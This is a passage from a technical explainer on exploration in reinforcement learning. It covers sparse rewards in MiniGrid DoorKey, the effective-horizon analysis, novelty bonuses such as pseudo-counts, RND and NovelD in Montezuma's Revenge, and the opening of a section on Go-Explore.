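### What the first success teaches

Until the first success, Q-learning only copies zeros from one state to another. A policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO has the same problem in a different form. In its basic version, it changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

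Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where the gradient ∇ is the change in θ that would make action aₜ more likely. The advantage Aₜ is how much better the return was than the agent predicted. If every return is zero and the agent predicts zero, every advantage is zero too. The only thing that can then change the policy is an entropy bonus, which pushes it back towards choosing all actions equally often.

A neural network's predictions start out as small random numbers, so the agent changes even before its first success, but it is learning from noise. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports that DoorKey returns stay at zero for much of training. Until the first success, the errors in the agent's predictions come mostly from comparing one bad estimate with another. This is a problem for methods that replay the experiences with the largest errors, because a large error does not yet mean anything important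 happened.

Suppose a Q-learning agent has the lucky eight-step episode described above. It stores its Q-values in a table, with a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.99, and for simplicity the reward is 1. The first success changes only one Q-value, the one for moving forward when the goal is straight ahead. Each time the agent repeats the episode, the value spreads back one more step.

| Step | Situation | Action | Q-value | First rises after success number |
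|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Goal straight ahead | move forward | 1.000 | 1 |
| 7 | In the right room, goal to the right | turn right | 0.990 | 2 |
| 6 | In the doorway | move forward | 0.980 | 3 |
| 5 | Open door ahead | move forward | 0.970 | 4 |
| 4 | At the locked door with the key | toggle | 0.961 | 5 |
| 3 | Holding the key, door to the left | turn left | 0.951 | 6 |
| 2 | Key straight ahead | pick up | 0.941 | 7 |
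| 1 | Start | move forward | 0.932 | 8 |

Being at the door with the key becomes valuable after the fifth success, and picking up the key becomes valuable after the seventh. Once the agent has also learned what the alternative actions lead to, their values differ only slightly. Dropping the key right after picking it up has a Q-value of 0.932, compared with 0.951 for turning towards the door, because dropping it wastes two steps. Without discounting, the agent would have no reason to hold on to the key.

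After its first success, the agent needs less luck to succeed again. Once the last few steps have positive Q-values, it only has to wander as far as the nearest of them, and the learned values guide it from there. If each success teaches the agent one more stage, starting with the last, then by the stage arithmetic the first success takes 8,000 episodes, the second 400 and the third 20. The agent spends 95% of those 8,420 episodes waiting for its first success.

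An experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the idea that practice near the goal helps with the rest of the task. They continued training six partly trained PPO agents in the 8×8 grid, with some episodes starting after the agent had picked up the key, unlocked the door or passed through it. They compared these agents with copies that always began at the normal start, and ran each comparison twice, once after freezing the part of the network that processes the agent's view. Success from the normal start improved in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

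PPO can credit every action in an episode after one success, instead of moving credit back one step per success. With the settings that Shi and colleagues used, and before the agent has learned to predict any reward, an action k steps before the last one gets 0.9405ᵏ times as much credit. In the eight-step episode, picking up the key gets 69% as much credit as the last action. Picking it up 100 steps before the last action would get only 0.2%. PPO also credits every useless action in the episode, such as dropping the key and picking it up again, so it takes more successes to find out which actions mattered.

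By the end, the agent fetches the key reliably, but nothing in its Q-table marks the key as a target. "Pick up" has a high Q-value because it leads to a state where some action already has a high Q-value, and the same is true of "turn right" in the other room.

### Choosing whatever makes luck more likely

Wandering helps an agent learn only if some actions noticeably improve its chances of reaching the reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured this in 155 tasks, which they call BRIDGE. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from a set of computer-generated games called Procgen, and 33 from MiniGrid, including DoorKey in all four sizes. Every action in these tasks has a fixed result, and episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, so the researchers could list every state, sometimes tens of millions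 of them, and calculate exactly how well an agent acting at random would do.

The Q-value of an action under the random policy is the return an agent can expect if it takes that action now and chooses all its later actions at random. In a task with a single reward of 1, this is the probability of reaching the goal by chance in the remaining time. Picking up the key raises this probability, even if it remains tiny. An agent that acts greedily on these Q-values chooses the action that would make it most likely to reach the goal if it acted randomly from then on.

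This rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 80 of those 104 within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. This suggests that PPO succeeds mostly where random behaviour is already enough to tell which actions are good, though it does not prove that PPO works by estimating the random policy's Q-values.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the rule into a learning algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP):

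1. In the starting state, try each action in m episodes, choosing all later actions at random.
2. Keep the action with the highest average return.
3. Repeat this for the next step, after replaying the actions already chosen, and continue to the end of the episode.

If single actions do not reveal enough, GORP can compare all sequences of k actions instead, and keep the first action of the best one. With A actions and episodes of T steps, it needs T²Aᵏm steps in total. Let mₖ be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is then

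H = minₖ (k + log_A mₖ)

and GORP's total cost is T²Aᴴ. Trying every possible sequence of actions would take about TAᵀ steps, so the effective horizon replaces the full length of the episode in the exponent.

A late reward does not necessarily make the effective horizon, H, large. If exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about as large as T, and GORP is no better than trying every sequence. But H is small if each right action earns a point and the agent receives all its points at the end, because a single right action then raises the average score even if every later action is random. DoorKey lies between these cases. Its only reward comes at the end, but many sequences earn it, and getting the key makes all of them more likely.

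GORP also shows that an agent can fetch a key without representing the key, the door or the goal. It produces only a list of actions, one for each step, so it would fail if the key were moved. It still found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the tasks.

The effective horizon is a good predictor of which tasks are hard. Across the tasks that each algorithm solved, the rank correlation between the effective horizon and the number of steps needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The covering length, which Liu and Brunskill used, had correlations of only 0.35 and 0.27, and its predictions were typically millions of times too high. In the 5×5 DoorKey grid, it predicts 3.85 billion steps for a task that PPO solved in about 70,000. Many of the states it covers have the key lying somewhere useless, and an agent can succeed without visiting most of them.

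*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with a 25% chance at each step that the environment repeats the agent's previous action, so a fixed list of actions no longer works. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still came within 5% of the best return in more than half of the tasks. The paper's new algorithm explores at random and uses a neural network to estimate these Q-values. It did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both solved, and never succeeded where both failed.

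### DoorKey from 5×5 to 16×16

The BRIDGE versions of DoorKey have six actions, a limit of 100 steps and one fixed layout for each size. The reward for success is 1, however long it takes. The table lists the shortest solution, the average return of a random agent, an upper bound on the effective horizon, and the number of training steps that PPO and DQN needed.

| Grid | States | Shortest solution | Random return | Effective horizon (at most) | PPO | DQN |
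|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 265 | 11 steps | 0.01 | 3.6 | 70,100 | 145,000 |
| 6×6 | 1,300 | 14 steps | 0.00 | 5.0 | 722,000 | 285,000 |
| 8×8 | 9,240 | 17 steps | 0.00 | 6.6 | 835,000 | 723,000 |
| 16×16 | 358,000 | 29 steps | 0.00 | 14.1 | over 5 million | over 5 million |

The random return in the 5×5 grid means that about one random episode in 100 succeeds. A random agent would produce a particular sequence of 11 actions only once in 363 million attempts, so nearly all of these successes take a longer route. In the larger grids, the random return rounds to zero, but random successes can still be frequent enough for an agent to learn from. PPO's 835,000 steps in the 8×8 grid amount to about 8,350 episodes, and its first success must have come during one of them.

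Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal at all four sizes, even at 16×16, where both algorithms failed. Picking up the key at that size still improves a random agent's chances, but too little for the agent to detect. If GORP compares single actions, the bounds correspond to about 105 random episodes per action in the 5×5 grid, 1,250 in the 6×6, 22,000 in the 8×8 and 17 billion in the 16×16.

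These are upper bounds, and GORP needed fewer steps in the two smallest grids, 817,000 for the 5×5 and 6.8 million for the 6×6. It failed to solve the 8×8 grid even after 100 million steps. PPO and DQN did far better there, probably because a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, while GORP learns each time step separately. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar gap in Pong.

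The researchers report that PPO and DQN both found an optimal policy on the 8×8 grid in under a million steps, which seems to contradict a separate table that gives both a final return of 0. Each step count is the median of five runs at the better of two settings, and each run stopped as soon as it found an optimal policy. At least three of the five runs at that setting therefore succeeded. The researchers don't explain which runs or settings the final returns come from.

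The two tables also disagree about other MiniGrid tasks, and not always in the same direction. In FourRooms, PPO has a final return of 1, but according to the step counts it never found an optimal policy. The tables probably use different runs or settings. It is less likely that the agents found a solution and then forgot it. The step counts are better evidence that PPO and DQN can solve the 8×8 grid, but the returns suggest that they may not do so reliably.

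BRIDGE also allows a comparison with directed exploration. R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every untried action as if it leads to a large reward, needs at most S × A × T steps for S states, A actions and episodes of T steps. This bound is 159,000 steps for the 5×5 grid, more than PPO actually needed. For the 16×16 grid, it is 215 million steps, compared with about 10¹⁵ for random exploration with GORP. Between the two grids, the R-MAX bound grows about 1,350 times, in proportion to the number of states, while the bound for random exploration grows 160 million times.

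### When chance is enough

In BRIDGE, the DoorKey layout never changes, so an agent can solve it by memorising one route. In the official version, the layout changes every episode, so the agent has to find the key and the door each time. With these changing layouts, results for the 8×8 grid vary widely.

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) reports that A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, solved the 8×8 grid with new layouts in nine of ten runs without any novelty reward. The runs averaged 2.8 million steps with the failed run counted as 10 million, so the nine successful runs averaged about 2 million. The researchers had tuned the settings by hand for this task, and they counted a run as successful once its average reward over eight consecutive episodes reached 1. This test is lenient, but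 a policy that still relied on luck would be very unlikely to pass it.

The results of Shi and colleagues are much weaker. They gave each agent a view of the whole grid and tested it on 200 layouts. In the 5×5 grid, PPO with one type of network solved every test episode in all three runs after about 524,000 training steps. With another network, it solved 83% on average. In the 8×8 grid, after four times as much training, no network averaged 1% without an entropy bonus. With a small bonus, the averages for four networks ranged from 1% to 26%, and the best single run reached 39%.

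For the network that gained the most from the bonus, the agent picked up the key in 72% of episodes with the bonus and 32% without it, and opened the door in 35% with it and 2% without. The agents without the bonus may have failed partly because they stopped wandering too early. There were only three runs per setting, and their results differed a lot, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

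The most negative result is from *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), where none of 30 PPO agents solved any of 100 new layouts of the 8×8 grid. But these agents may have had very little training. The researchers tested each agent every 10,000 steps and judged that it had stopped improving once its success rate barely changed over five tests. An agent that never succeeds meets this condition after about 50,000 steps, and it then received only 100,000 more. BRIDGE's agents needed over 700,000 steps for a single layout. When the researchers first trained the agents to imitate 20,000 expert actions, the same 100,000 steps produced a 66% success rate, so PPO could use successful experience once it had some.

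Undirected exploration can therefore succeed in DoorKey. It works easily in the 5×5 grid, and it can work in the 8×8 grid with a few million steps, suitable settings and a policy that stays random for long enough. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), all the methods quickly learned the 8×8 grid with one key, the setting the researchers had used to tune PPO. In the 16×16 grid with four keys, only one method came close to the best possible return, and it used symbolic knowledge of the task to guide its exploration.

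A rough test is to compare the number of episodes in the training budget with the number a random agent needs for one success. A budget of five million steps allows 50,000 episodes of 100 steps, which is plenty if one episode in several thousand succeeds but far too few if one in several billion does. The time limit affects both numbers. BRIDGE limits episodes to 100 steps, while the official limit for the 16×16 grid is 2,560, so its agents had more attempts but far less time in each. Their failure on that grid does not show how a random agent would do under the official limit.

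As tasks get longer, they soon require more training steps than is practical. MiniGrid's KeyCorridor tasks, in which the agent has to search several rooms for a key, show the same pattern as DoorKey. In BRIDGE, PPO solved one version in about a million steps but failed to solve the next larger one within 5 million. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) describes random exploration as unlikely to ever find a reward in an even larger version.

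## Novelty rewards in Montezuma's Revenge

One remedy for sparse rewards is to give the agent an extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely or never seen. This intrinsic reward is called a novelty reward or an exploration bonus. Researchers developed the best-known versions largely on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground pyramid and collects keys to open its doors. Most early agents never left the first room.

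### The first room

The player's character starts on a ledge near the top of the room, with a locked door on either side. To reach the key, it has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge on the right, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull that rolls along the floor, and climb a third ladder on the left. It then has to go back to open a door. Touching the skull or falling too far costs a life and sends the character back, as a wrong action does in the combination lock. The key gives 100 points, and no earlier step gives any.

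The original 2015 DQN explored with epsilon-greedy and scored 0. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) lists an average of 0.02 points for DQN after 200 million frames. Shortening the game does not help much either, since PPO and DQN both ended with 0 out of a possible 100 in BRIDGE's 15-step version.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. At that rate, an agent that played at random for all of DQN's training, about 50 million decisions, would pick up the key around a hundred times. But DQN soon stops playing at random and mostly repeats the actions it currently rates highest, which don't particularly tend to lead to the key. When it does get the key,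 that step is only one of the million recent steps it stores and learns from. Burda and colleagues therefore say that the early failures were not necessarily failures of exploration. By 2018, several agents without special exploration methods could reliably score about 2,500.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, the agent receives

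task reward + β/√N(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 on the first visit, 0.05 on the fourth and 0.01 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, because the uncertainty of an average of N noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Bellemare and colleagues point to an earlier proof that bonuses no larger than β/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

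Suppose an agent in the two-room key task has visited every square of the left room 100 times without picking up the key. Each of those states gives a bonus of only β/10. Picking up the key takes the agent to a state it has never visited, which gives the full β. The other 15 squares also become new states once the agent holds the key. The agent's Q-value for picking up the key therefore rises after the first pickup, long before the agent reaches the goal.

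Counting does not work directly in an Atari game, where the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice and nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they calculate from a density model. This is a program that learns how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives a screen x, and ρ′ the probability it would give x after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, x would have appeared N̂ times in n̂ screens, so

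ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving these two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more viewing raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, and the bonus is a tenth as large. The bonus depends on how much the model still has to learn about the screen. A screen the agent has never seen can have a positive pseudo-count if it looks like earlier ones.

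Their density model shrinks the screen to 42 × 42 grey pixels and predicts each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left. They checked the pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a road, by alternately leaving the chicken at the bottom and sending it across. By the end, it had been at the bottom about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than these numbers and in a different ratio, but they were close to zero for the first crossing and stayed lower for the top than for the bottom.

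In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, while the same agent without it had visited two. Both agents also differed from standard DQN in that they learned partly from the total reward that followed each action, instead of only from one-step updates. Without this change, the agent with the bonus still explored more than the other, but its Q-values became unreliable and its score soon fell.

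### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues introduced a bonus that needs no density model. Random Network Distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks that both turn a screen into a list of numbers. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for the same screen. The second, the predictor, learns to copy the target's output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

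bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. If the target turns a screen into (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor guesses (0.1, −1.0), the bonus is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the error is high for unfamiliar screens and falls as they become familiar.

A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every possible screen, which would end the bonus everywhere. To test whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the predictor trained on more examples of it, so the predictor had not learned the whole target from the zeros.

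RND's bonus is harder to interpret than a count. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the bonus is a distance between two vectors, that it has no fixed scale, and that how fast it fades depends on how the predictor learns. Burda and colleagues handle the scale by dividing the bonus by a running measure of how much the intrinsic returns vary.

They also had the agent estimate its future game score and future bonuses separately, then add the two estimates. The score estimate stops at the end of each game, but the bonus estimate continues into the next one. Otherwise, the agent would lose all its future bonuses when it died, and it would avoid risky jumps that might lead to new rooms. Bellemare and colleagues had seen a similar effect with A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm. With a pseudo-count bonus, A3C averaged 1,127 points when an episode lasted the whole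 game, but only 143 when each lost life ended the episode.

Estimating the score and the bonuses separately also allows a different discount factor, γ, for each. Rewards in the game can be hundreds of steps apart. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, but with γ = 0.999 it counts for 74%. Using 0.999 for the score greatly improved the agent's results, but using it for the bonuses as well made the results worse.

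| Agent | Training frames | Rooms visited | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without a bonus | 50 million | 2 | near 0 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 50 million | 15 | 2,461 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 100 million | not reported | 3,439 |
| PPO without a bonus | 1.97 billion | not reported | 2,497 |
| PPO with RND | 1.97 billion | often 22 | 8,152 |
| PPO with RND, 1,024 games in parallel | about 16 billion | not reported | 10,070 |

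The average human score is 4,753. One RND run visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and scored 17,500 in its best game. These RND results were records in 2018, though Go-Explore later passed 400,000 points by a different method. They took 1.97 billion frames, a little over a year of play at the game's normal speed. The best comparison in the table is between PPO with and without RND, because both used the same learning algorithm and amount of training.

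### Why the agent fetches the key

In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell whether the agent fetches the key for its 100 points or for its novelty. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND bonus alone, without the game's points. These agents still picked up keys, opened doors and consistently found more than half of the rooms. In the best setting, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best game score of 6,700 points. The agents did not keep scoring that well, because the bonus shrank as they collected the same objects again.

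The bonus for picking up the key does not depend on what the key is for. If a designer replaces the door in the two-room key task with solid wall, an agent with a count bonus still learns to fetch the key, because the 16 states in which it holds the key are still new. It stops only when those states have become familiar. If the door does open, the Q-value of picking up the key comes to include the bonuses from the second room too. The agent's behaviour then depends partly on the key's use, but this is because the key has led to more novelty.

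The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but the agent can use each key only once, and the last room lies behind two locked doors. The agent therefore has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would give points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, and that their agent saved them only occasionally, by luck. They concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time.

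The agent also receives a novelty reward only after it reaches something new, so it has to pick up the key once before it can learn that doing so gives a bonus. Bonuses along the way help by drawing the agent to less familiar parts of the room, but the first pick-up still takes some luck. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to remove this limitation by adding a bonus to the Q-values themselves, so that they are likely to be high before the agent's first visit. The paper reports tests on simple control problems and Atari games.

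### Useless novelty and the noisy television

Novelty rewards should work badly when most new states are useless. Suppose ten squares of the left room in the key task each have a lamp, and a seventh action toggles the lamp on the agent's square. The lamps have 1,024 possible combinations, so there are now 16,384 states without the key instead of 16. An agent with a count bonus can keep finding new states for thousands of steps without touching the key. It can easily be slower than a uniformly random agent, which wastes one action in seven on the lamps and so, without a time limit, needs only a sixth more steps on average than before.

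Burda and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their own agent. Once it had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a skull or moving in and out between laser gates. They suggest that these moments stay relatively new because they are hard to reach and the agent has seen few of them.

Atari games also contain changes that register as novel but do not affect what the agent should do. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) used errors in predicting what happens next as a bonus. After a dramatic change of scene in one game, the predictor could not adapt quickly, and the agent received almost the same bonus in nearly every state. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* identifies the game as Q*bert and notes that the values of the actions had not changed. It concludes that novelty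 measures need to account for whether a state is relevant to the task.

In the noisy-television problem, a more extreme case, an agent receives a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next image, and it is in a room with a television that shows random static. It can never learn to predict the static, so the bonus never fades and the agent has a reason to watch forever. Tossing a coin would have the same effect.

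Burda and colleagues found a natural version of this in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. When they replaced RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, and kept everything else the same, the agent learned to go back and forth between two rooms. Its final average score was 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for PPO with no bonus.

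RND avoids this problem because the predictor has to reproduce the target's output for the current screen, and that output is always the same for a given screen. But noise can still affect the agent. If a television shows an endless variety of pictures, each may be unfamiliar to the predictor, and the error can stay high for a long time.

Rewards based on visit counts may be less sensitive to randomness than RND. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a network to predict a fresh set of coin flips, scored as +1 or −1, each time the agent visits a state. After N visits, the best prediction is the average of the flips, whose square is 1/N in expectation, so the network's output can be used to estimate the count. On the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, this method, RND and an older pseudo-count method did about equally well.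 When the researchers made the game repeat actions more often, the coin-flip method did better than RND.

### Do the bonuses help in other games?

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers had paid too much attention to Montezuma's Revenge. Published studies also used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which made it hard to tell how much the bonuses contributed. Taïga's team therefore added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained it five times per game, for 200 million frames each time.

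They tested RND, pseudo-counts from two density models, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). ICM gives a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, but describes the screen only by features that help identify which action the agent took. This is meant to leave out changes the agent does not control. They compared these bonuses with epsilon-greedy and with NoisyNets, a method that adds adjustable random noise to the network's weights.

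In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far above epsilon-greedy, while ICM did only slightly better than the methods without a bonus. RND, though newer, was no better than the pseudo-counts. The advantage of these methods took time to appear. After 50 million frames, RND and the pseudo-counts averaged between 2,500 and 2,800 points, compared with 2,493 for NoisyNets, which uses no bonus, and 553 for epsilon-greedy.

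Taïga and colleagues saw no clear difference between the bonuses and epsilon-greedy on the six other Atari games that researchers class as hard to explore with sparse rewards. Epsilon-greedy did best on one of them, Gravitar. Across 60 games, the bonuses lowered scores about as much as they raised them. After 50 million frames, for example, one kind of pseudo-count raised the average score in Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228 but lowered it in Robotank from 62 to 5. Adjusting the settings on five other games instead of Montezuma's Revenge did not change the overall result. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

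They suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of a bonus. It replays surprising steps more often than others, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that brings the agent back to the same place. Two other results fit this explanation. Dabney and colleagues found that pseudo-counts lowered Rainbow's median score across 57 games, from 2.26 with epsilon-greedy to 1.73. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and has no special exploration method, did about as well in Montezuma's Revenge as Rainbow with ICM. This second result is weaker support than it seems, since ICM was the least successful bonus in that game.

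The comparison was not entirely fair to RND. It used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to RND's original results, as Taïga, Fedus and colleagues wrote in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study. In the experiments of Burda and colleagues, which included those techniques, the bonus more than tripled PPO's score in Montezuma's Revenge. It also raised the score in Venture from 0 to 1,859 and in Private Eye from 105 to 8,666, but made little or no difference in Gravitar, Pitfall! and Solaris. In both studies, a bonus that helped greatly in one game could do nothing in another, but the results differ on how many games benefit.

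Part of the harm comes from mixing the bonus into the reward, because the agent then gives up points to look for novelty. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found the same problem when training language models on mathematics, where adding an RND-style bonus directly to the reward made the results worse. Using the bonus only to train separate explorer models raised the average score on five tests from 45.6 to 48.9, while four times as much ordinary training raised it only to 47.3.

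### A reward at the edge of the known region

A novelty bonus can also keep an agent inside territory it already knows. *BeBold* (2020) describes agents that go back and forth between two states because each becomes slightly less familiar than the other in turn. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, developed the same idea further by rewarding only increases in novelty. For a step from state s to state s′, the bonus is

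max[novelty(s′) − α · novelty(s), 0]

NovelD gives the agent a novelty bonus only on its first visit to a state in each episode, so the agent cannot collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth. NovelD measures novelty with RND's prediction error, and a scaling factor of α = 0.5 worked best.

An example from the paper, with α = 1, shows how RND and NovelD differ. One route stays inside the known region, and its six states have novelties of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The other crosses a well-known area and then enters a new one, with novelties of 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The novelties sum to 3.5 for the first route and 3.4 for the second, so RND rewards staying inside slightly more. NovelD gives the first route a reward of 0 and the second 1.9.

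Zhang and colleagues tested this in a world with no task reward and four corridors, which were 40, 10, 30 and 10 squares long. The RND agent visited one short corridor about 70,000 times, the other 26,000 times, and each of the long ones 200 times. The NovelD agent visited each corridor between 23,000 and 31,000 times. In a MiniGrid task with seven rooms, NovelD reached every room within 4.6 million steps, while RND had not got past the fifth room after 9.8 million.

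Zhang and colleagues then trained agents on harder MiniGrid tasks for 120 million steps. In the hardest, the doors are locked, the keys are inside boxes, and balls block the doors. NovelD solved all the tasks they tried, including several on which every other method scored zero. It learned to move the balls out of the way, although it received no task reward for doing so. They also report that NovelD outperformed RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

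The first-visit rule explains part of this success. Adding it to RND improved RND's results, though not to NovelD's level, and removing it from NovelD made NovelD worse. Resetting the record in each episode is particularly useful when the layout changes. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) found that RND and ICM, which measure novelty over all of training, did poorly in simulated buildings that had little in common, while a bonus that reset each episode did well. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the pyramid is always the same, measuring novelty over all of training worked better.

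NovelD still rewards novelty whether or not it is useful. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024) replaced RND inside NovelD with counts based on the agent's progress in the task, as measured by a function that a language model wrote. This version needed fewer steps on MiniGrid tasks with keys and obstacles. Unlike the other bonuses, it relies on prior knowledge of what counts as progress.

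A more recent method, ENTINEX, looks for the edge of the known region in a different way. Park and Lee (2026), in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, published in July 2026, consider how new the next state would be after each possible action. They turn these values into probabilities, with more probability for actions that lead to newer states:

ψ(a|s) ∝ exp(expected novelty after action a)

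In the middle of the known region, all actions lead to about equally familiar states, so the probabilities are nearly equal and their entropy is high. At the edge, some actions lead to much newer states and the entropy is low. The agent's bonus is the negative of this entropy. With four actions that all lead to states with a novelty of 0, the bonus is −1.39. If one of them leads to a state with a novelty of 3, the bonus rises to −0.53. ENTINEX therefore rewards the agent for being somewhere from which it could cross the edge, whereas NovelD rewards the crossing itself. ENTINEX needs a learned model to predict the results of actions the agent has not taken.

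Park and Lee tested ENTINEX on simulated robots with sparse or delayed rewards. In one walking task, it reached an average return of 706, while RND, ICM, NovelD and another novelty method failed to learn effectively. It also beat NovelD on most tasks when both used the same measure of novelty. Park and Lee acknowledge that its several learned parts require more computation and may make training unstable. The tasks mostly reward moving far from the start and contain no keys or doors, so the results are weak evidence of how ENTINEX would perform in Montezuma's Revenge.

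### Novelty rewards in DoorKey

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four intrinsic rewards on MiniGrid tasks, including DoorKey. They added each reward to PPO and trained for 40 million frames, with five runs per setting and layouts that changed between episodes. The first reward was a count bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent had seen a given view. The second was ICM, and the third rewarded the policy's entropy. The fourth, DIAYN, used the first 25 million frames to learn ten skills without any task reward, rewarding each skill for visiting states that distinguished it from the others.

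The table gives the average number of frames the agent took to reach the goal for the first time and for the third time. In the 16×16 grid, the agent received MiniGrid's usual numerical description of its view. In the 8×8 grid, it received a colour image of the same area, and the researchers grouped similar images before counting them. The DIAYN figures are for the second stage, when the agent trained on the task itself.

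| Method | 16×16, first success | 16×16, third success | 8×8 images, first success | 8×8 images, third success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1,242,000 | 3,187,000 | 31,000 | 76,000 |
| Count bonus | 496,000 | 783,000 | 93,000 | 144,000 |
| ICM | 1,089,000 | 1,684,000 | 445,000 | 714,000 |
| Entropy bonus | 595,000 | 3,301,000 | 27,000 | 125,000 |
| DIAYN | 2,087,000 | 2,517,000 | never | never |

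PPO alone reached the goal in the 16×16 grid after an average of 1.2 million frames, which is about 485 episodes at the official limit of 2,560 steps. An agent can therefore solve even the largest standard DoorKey grid by chance if it has enough time in each episode. But by the end of its 40 million frames, PPO had found the reward several times and still hadn't learned to reach it reliably.

With the numerical view, the count bonus gave the best results, and Kayal and colleagues report that it obtained the highest return in the 16×16 grid. The agent's view includes what it is carrying, so picking up the key makes familiar views new. The entropy bonus, which does not reward reaching new states, led to a first success almost as quickly as the count bonus, but to a third success only after 3.3 million frames. These averages are uncertain because, for the count bonus, the spread between runs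 was as large as the average time to the first success.

With image observations, agents using the count bonus took about three times as long to find the first reward as agents using PPO alone. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to their method of grouping images, which missed important details such as the key. A count bonus can't encourage an agent to seek out situations that differ only in details the grouping misses.

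## Remembering places and returning to them in Go-Explore

A novelty reward encourages an agent to return to the edge of the territory it knows, but the agent can forget the way or make a mistake on the route. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) proposed *Go-Explore*, an algorithm that stores the places an agent has reached and returns the agent to one of them before it explores from there by acting at random.

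### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that novelty-seeking agents did poorly on the hardest games for two main reasons. One is what they call detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising frontier. In their example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half the west maze, then happens to wander into the east maze and explores all of it. By then the agent can probably no longer get through the west maze, because neural networks tend to lose skills that they stop practising. The explored half is also no longer new, so it gives almost no bonus that could lead the agent back to the unexplored half. Letting the bonuses slowly grow back might not help, because the agent could lose the frontier again.

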